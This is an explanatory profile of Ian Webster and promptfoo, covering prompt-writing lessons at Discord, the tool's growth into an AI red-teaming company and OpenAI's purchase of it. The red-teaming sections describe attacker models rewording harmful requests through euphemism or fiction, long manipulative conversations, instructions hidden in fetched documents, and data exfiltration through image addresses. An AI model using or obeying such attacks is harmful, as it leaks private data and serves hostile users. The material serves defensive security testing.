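His advice to cut instructions from prompts has lasted better. Whenever an eval exposed a failure, the team was tempted to add another instruction. These additions helped at first, but less each time, and eventually they made the chatbot worse. Deleting many of the instructions and leaving more to the model's judgement "made a big difference". How long a prompt can be before it hurts performance depends on the model, so the limit Discord reached in 2023 is a poor guide to newer ones. Developers can still find a model's limit by removing instructions and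 rerunning the tests.

Prompts also tied developers to one supplier. Webster thought OpenAI had a "crushing advantage" because everyone had learned to write prompts that suited GPT models. A team that got worse results from the same prompt on Anthropic's Claude or Llama might wrongly blame the model. He advised adapting the prompt to each model before comparing them. OpenAI's advantage was specific to that period, but comparing models is still unfair if people spent months refining the prompt for only one of them.

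### Red teaming

Webster divided the protection of an LLM application into work done before launch, such as red teaming and legal review, and filters that block bad messages after launch. More companies were selling filters, but he thought the work before launch mattered more.

He explained the danger by pointing out that a one-in-a-million failure will happen 200 times across 200 million users. This assumes one chance per user, and the real number depends on how many replies the chatbot writes. Failures this rare are hard to find with ordinary testing, since a tester would need to send about three million random messages to have a 95% chance of seeing one at least once. Searching for failures deliberately, as hostile users do, is far more efficient.

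His team began by using a model without safety training to write harmful requests, so that no person had to. Webster warned that any chatbot on the public internet would receive such requests within ten minutes. By 2024, most leading models refused harmful requests that were direct.

Attacks designed for a particular application worked better. A language model acting as the attacker sent a request to the application. A judge used the response to guide the attacker in rewording the request, for instance with a euphemism or a fictional setting, and the attacker tried again. Webster said that this produced much more harmful responses than direct requests did, but he showed selected examples and gave no success rates.

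He was also concerned about failures that did not involve dangerous content. A chatbot might reveal personal information, invent facts, offer political opinions or, if it was built for customer service, do a user's homework. The team built a view in promptfoo that sorted such findings into categories, including legal and brand risk, so that each organisation could focus on the ones it cared about.

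Webster did not say whether Clyde itself went through this process before its launch. By his account, Clyde was already live and the role-play trick was public when the team had to think about how to counter it.

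## How did promptfoo grow from a side project into a company that OpenAI bought?

Webster released promptfoo in spring 2023 as a free program for comparing prompts. It grew into a security company with 23 employees, whose software attacks customers' AI products to find weaknesses. OpenAI agreed to buy the company less than three years after the first release.

### The first version

Webster was experimenting with language models in his spare time and wanted a better way to test his prompts. In their 2024 podcast, Webster and Midha discussed how he wrote promptfoo for his own projects, then used it on Clyde because he had the same problem at work.

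The first version worked like this:

1. The developer writes a settings file listing the prompts to compare, the models to run them on and a set of test cases. Each prompt has blanks, and each test case supplies the words that fill them.
2. The developer adds checks that a good answer should pass.
3. The program runs every combination of prompt, model and test case. Three prompts, two models and ten test cases produce 60 answers.
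4. It applies the checks to each answer.
5. It shows the answers side by side in a table, with passes and failures marked.

The example in *Intro*, part of Promptfoo's early documentation, compares three prompts that ask how a technology will affect an industry. Promptfoo runs each prompt with several pairs of technologies and industries and checks the answers. Prompt 3 meets 80% of the requirements, while prompts 1 and 2 meet 40% each. The developer would then try to improve prompt 3 and run the test again. A score of 80% can come from as few as five checks, and one changed answer would then move it by 20 points. Small differences between prompts therefore mean little without many more test cases.

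The checks could be very simple. In *promptfoo*, Willison (2023) pointed to one that fails any answer containing the phrase "AI language model". Like the lower-case check at Discord, it takes almost no computing power and catches a chatbot slipping out of character.

Webster thought tests like these should be free. He compared charging for them to charging programmers to run unit tests. Running them locally also saved him from going through finance and procurement at Discord "just to run a couple of tests".

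### When it started

*How Promptfoo is restoring trust and security in generative AI* (2025), a profile by the promptfoo investor Insight Partners, dates the idea to 2022 and says that Webster then worked on it alone for two years. The public record begins in 2023. The software index ecosyste.ms dates the code's GitHub page, originally under Webster's own account, to 28 April and the first packaged release to 3 May.

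Discord was experimenting with OpenAI's models in 2022, so Webster may well have had the idea then. But in a16z's *Ian Webster & Joel de la Garza*, he dated the Discord work that contributed to the first version to 2023. The two years he spent working alone only make sense if they are counted from when he had the idea, since his co-founder joined 14 months after the first release.

The founders say they founded the company in 2024, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI's Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap* gives the month as July. The copy of Webster's LinkedIn profile lists July 2024 as his last month at Discord, so he probably set up the company while he still worked there.

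### From evals to red teaming

Webster has often described three stages in how teams test AI products. They start with "vibes", trying a few messages and judging the replies by feel, which he thought got a product about halfway to release. Then they write evals for the things users are supposed to do, and finally they red-team the product. His team at Discord went through these stages in a few months, and he later saw promptfoo's users do the same.

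The company also moved toward security testing. Webster and D'Angelo recalled in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that tests for security, safety and other risky behaviour turned out to be "the biggest blockers to shipping AI", especially at large companies. There was probably a commercial reason too, although they don't mention it. Webster had said that evals were a commodity and should be free, which left him little to sell. Large companies already paid for security testing, and their security teams could delay a launch until someone had done it.

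To start a red-team test, the customer describes what the application is for, who uses it and what those people should not be able to see or do. Promptfoo then writes attacks for that application, whereas older security scanners use a fixed list of known attacks. It refines its attacks according to the results, as was done at Discord.

Many of the attacks are now long conversations that start innocently. The harmful request may come 30 or 50 messages later, once the earlier messages have made the application more likely to comply. This is tedious for a human tester, who may have to start over after a refusal at message 12. Webster said that software could hold 30,000 conversations where people might manage a couple of dozen. Often the most successful approach was a story a con artist might tell an office worker, such as one in which the manager is away, a client is waiting and the request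 is urgent.

Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, counts 134 plug-ins in the product, each generating attacks that test for one kind of failure, such as revealing personal data or breaking a business rule. The customer gets a report listing the attacks that worked and suggesting fixes. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a clean report doesn't prove that the customer's system is safe, because even thousands of attacks may miss a weakness.

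### Why he tests the application

Webster argues that many of the most damaging failures come from how a developer connects a model to data and tools, so the model's maker can't find them in advance. The most common one he saw in agents was poor access control. If a developer lets a customer-service agent read every customer's records, a user may be able to get it to show someone else's. The proper fix is ordinary code that checks who is asking before it releases a record, though a more cautious model would also make such leaks harder.

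Joel de la Garza, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, described a case at his own firm. A supplier had added an AI feature for asking questions about the firm's investment data. The feature refused to show another firm's report when asked for it by name, but when someone typed "show me my report", it went through data belonging to the supplier's other customers.

Documents are another weak point because an application that uses RAG may treat the text it fetches as trustworthy, which lets an attacker hide instructions in a web page or file. An application may also do things its owner never intended. For example, Webster found that Amazon's assistant for questions about product reviews would do a user's homework.

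He also borrows Simon Willison's idea of the "lethal trifecta", which says an agent is unsafe if it combines untrusted text, access to private data and a way to send data out. The last of these can be easy to miss. If a chat window loads images from the web, an attacker can get the agent to put private data into an image's address, which sends the data to the attacker's server when the image loads. Clyde had this weakness, since it could read channel history, search the web and display images.

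Midha said in 2024, citing Webster, that more than 30% of promptfoo's red-team scans found a critical vulnerability. Webster defined a critical vulnerability as an agent giving users powers they shouldn't have, or an application producing seriously harmful content. The figure covers only applications whose developers chose to scan them, and the company set the definition and did the counting, so it is weak evidence of how common such problems are in AI products generally. The individual cases support Webster's argument better, because testing the model alone would not have revealed them.

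His argument also shaped his view of regulation. In the company's July 2024 funding announcement, Webster wrote that "regulation misses the actual risks to consumers". He thought the debate focused too much on existential threats and too little on harms already happening. Only about five large AI labs had specialised red teams, he said, and everyone else was "left in the dark". According to the introduction to his podcast with Midha, he favours regulating applications and uses rather than models.

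He had a business interest in this view, since he sold tests for applications. The view is also incomplete, because testing an application protects people only if its developer wants to find the failures. Someone who builds an application to cause harm won't run those tests, and safeguards in the model may be the only obstacle.

A year later the company was more positive about regulation, at least as a reason to buy its product. Webster and D'Angelo told customers in *Promptfoo Raises $18.4M Series A to Build the Definitive AI Security Stack* that the European Union's AI Act included fines for insufficient testing. Sacra also expected the Act to increase demand for testing. This is consistent with Webster's preference for regulating uses, because much of the Act regulates them, but it suggests that regulation can push companies to look for the failures he was worried about.

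### D'Angelo and the investors

Michael D'Angelo joined as co-founder and chief technology officer in July 2024. He had been running engineering and AI at Smile ID, which checks people's identities for banks and phone companies across Africa. Before that, he co-founded Arthena, an art investment company that Masterworks bought in 2023.

Webster calls D'Angelo a longtime friend. They may have met at Planetary Resources, which had bought Asterank and then hired Webster. D'Angelo's published résumé lists an internship there from January to May 2014, when Webster probably still worked there. D'Angelo also writes in it that he led development of promptfoo's "core evaluation framework". The framework was more than a year old when he joined promptfoo, so he must mean later versions.

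Andreessen Horowitz led the company's first funding round, of $5 million, in July 2024. Several executives invested their own money, including Tobi Lütke of Shopify and Stanislav Vishnevskiy, Discord's chief technology officer. In July 2025 Insight Partners led a second round of $18.4 million, and its managing director Ganesh Bell joined the board. Webster and D'Angelo wanted promptfoo to automatically test every change to a prompt, model or tool and block any that failed.

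The two rounds add up to $23.4 million. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) gives $23.6 million, while CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* gives about $22 million. Estimates of the company's value differ more. Sacra puts it at $85.5 million after the second round, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* rounds this to $86 million, citing the data firm PitchBook. CRN, also citing PitchBook, gives about $119 million. The companies did not disclose the price OpenAI paid.

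The original tool stayed free. According to Sacra, the free version includes all the evaluation features and up to 10,000 red-team requests a month. Companies pay for more requests, shared dashboards, support and the option to run the whole platform on their own servers.

### How many people use it

The company and its investors supplied nearly all of the usage figures, which differed slightly even in July 2025. Insight Partners' press release, *Promptfoo Raises $18.4 Million Series A to Build Definitive AI Security Stack* (2025), has a lower number of developers than the company's post.

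| Date | Developers | Fortune 500 companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | over 25,000 | not given | Webster |
| July 2025 | over 100,000 | more than 30 | Insight Partners |
| July 2025 | over 125,000 | "more than 30" and "40+" | Webster and D'Angelo |
| December 2025 | more than 200,000 | over 80 | Insight Partners |
| March 2026 | more than 350,000 | more than 25%, or over 125 | Webster and D'Angelo |

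The figures don't all measure the same thing. The 2025 post first describes the 125,000 developers as people who "use" the software, then as people who have downloaded it. The 2026 total includes everyone who has ever used it, and the founders say 130,000 are active each month. The monthly figure is more useful, but there is no earlier one to compare it with.

The company counts are also vague. In July 2025 the founders counted about 40 companies that ran promptfoo "in production", and in March 2026 they counted over 125 with teams that "rely on it". A company could qualify for the second count with one team using the free version, so the number of paying customers may not have risen similarly.

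Some press reports used old numbers. In March 2026, The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* repeated the previous summer's figures of 125,000 developers and 30-plus companies. Promptfoo's press page, which describes the company as part of OpenAI, still lists 300,000 developers.

Promptfoo's GitHub stars rose from about 3,000 in May 2024 to nearly 22,000 in June 2026, according to ecosyste.ms. Stars measure interest rather than use, but the increase independently supports the claim of rapid growth. The June 2026 count was about seven times Textbelt's in 2025.

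### The sale to OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) announced the agreement on 9 March in *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo*. It wanted promptfoo's technology for Frontier, a platform it had launched a month earlier for companies to build and run AI agents. These agents can use a company's customer records and internal systems, so a successful attack could do much more damage than a chatbot's rude reply. OpenAI planned to build red teaming into Frontier and to give customers records of their tests for audits.

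Before buying promptfoo, OpenAI had featured it in a 2024 training session for developers, and its rival Anthropic had published a nine-lesson course that used the tool.

The founders said that joining OpenAI would give them more resources and access to research on the models themselves. Competition may also have influenced them. In December 2025, Webster called the market "hot [and] crowded" and expected the largest companies to choose their AI security suppliers within about a year. Sacra lists several competitors that bigger security firms had bought or agreed to buy, including Lakera, which Check Point bought. Those firms could add AI testing to products that customers already had, while promptfoo had to win each customer separately.

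### Can it stay independent?

People use promptfoo to decide which company's model to buy and whether it is safe, and OpenAI, one of those companies, now owns it. The Next Web noted that developers had adopted the tool believing that it didn't belong to any one supplier. Sacra thinks promptfoo is unlikely to lose the ability to test other companies' models. It sees a greater risk that customers who use several models will choose a competitor without an apparent conflict of interest.

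Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep the tool open source and to continue supporting "a diverse range of providers and models". D'Angelo repeated this in a LinkedIn post quoted by CRN. In its announcement, OpenAI committed to continuing the open-source project but didn't mention competitors' models, so that part of the promise comes only from the founders.

Promptfoo's MIT licence gives users some protection, because other developers could continue from the existing version if OpenAI neglected it. But they would not automatically get everything the company runs, including the models it trains to write attacks. Without those models, a public copy of the code might be much less effective at red teaming, even if its evals worked as before.

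The sale is also in tension with Webster's 2024 statement that it was "not acceptable" to leave safety to the labs that make the models. At the time, he proposed open-source tools for everyone else. Whether the sale undermines that approach depends on how well OpenAI maintains the free version.

So far it has kept the promise. Ecosyste.ms lists a release on 28 May 2026, almost three months after the announcement, still under the MIT licence. Promptfoo's GitHub page still lists side-by-side comparisons of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The number of outside contributors has grown from the 248 reported by The Next Web in March to 323 on the company's website. A few months of releases can't rule out a bias towards OpenAI, which would more likely appear gradually, for example in which models got new features first.

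On 3 June, OpenAI (2026) published *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo*, a guide for users of the evaluation product it was closing. OpenAI's *Working with evals* gives the scheduled shutdown date as 30 November. OpenAI now has a practical reason to maintain promptfoo, because it is sending customers there. Those customers are moving from a service on OpenAI's platform to a tool that can test its competitors' models. They have to rebuild their tests by hand, and OpenAI warned that some scores might not match the old ones.

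The purchase appears to have closed, since the company's website and GitHub page both describe promptfoo as "now part of OpenAI", but neither gives a date. Webster's current job is unclear, because promptfoo's *Securing the Future of AI* still lists him as chief executive and co-founder, without a title at OpenAI. He probably works inside Frontier, since D'Angelo had said that the team would work there.
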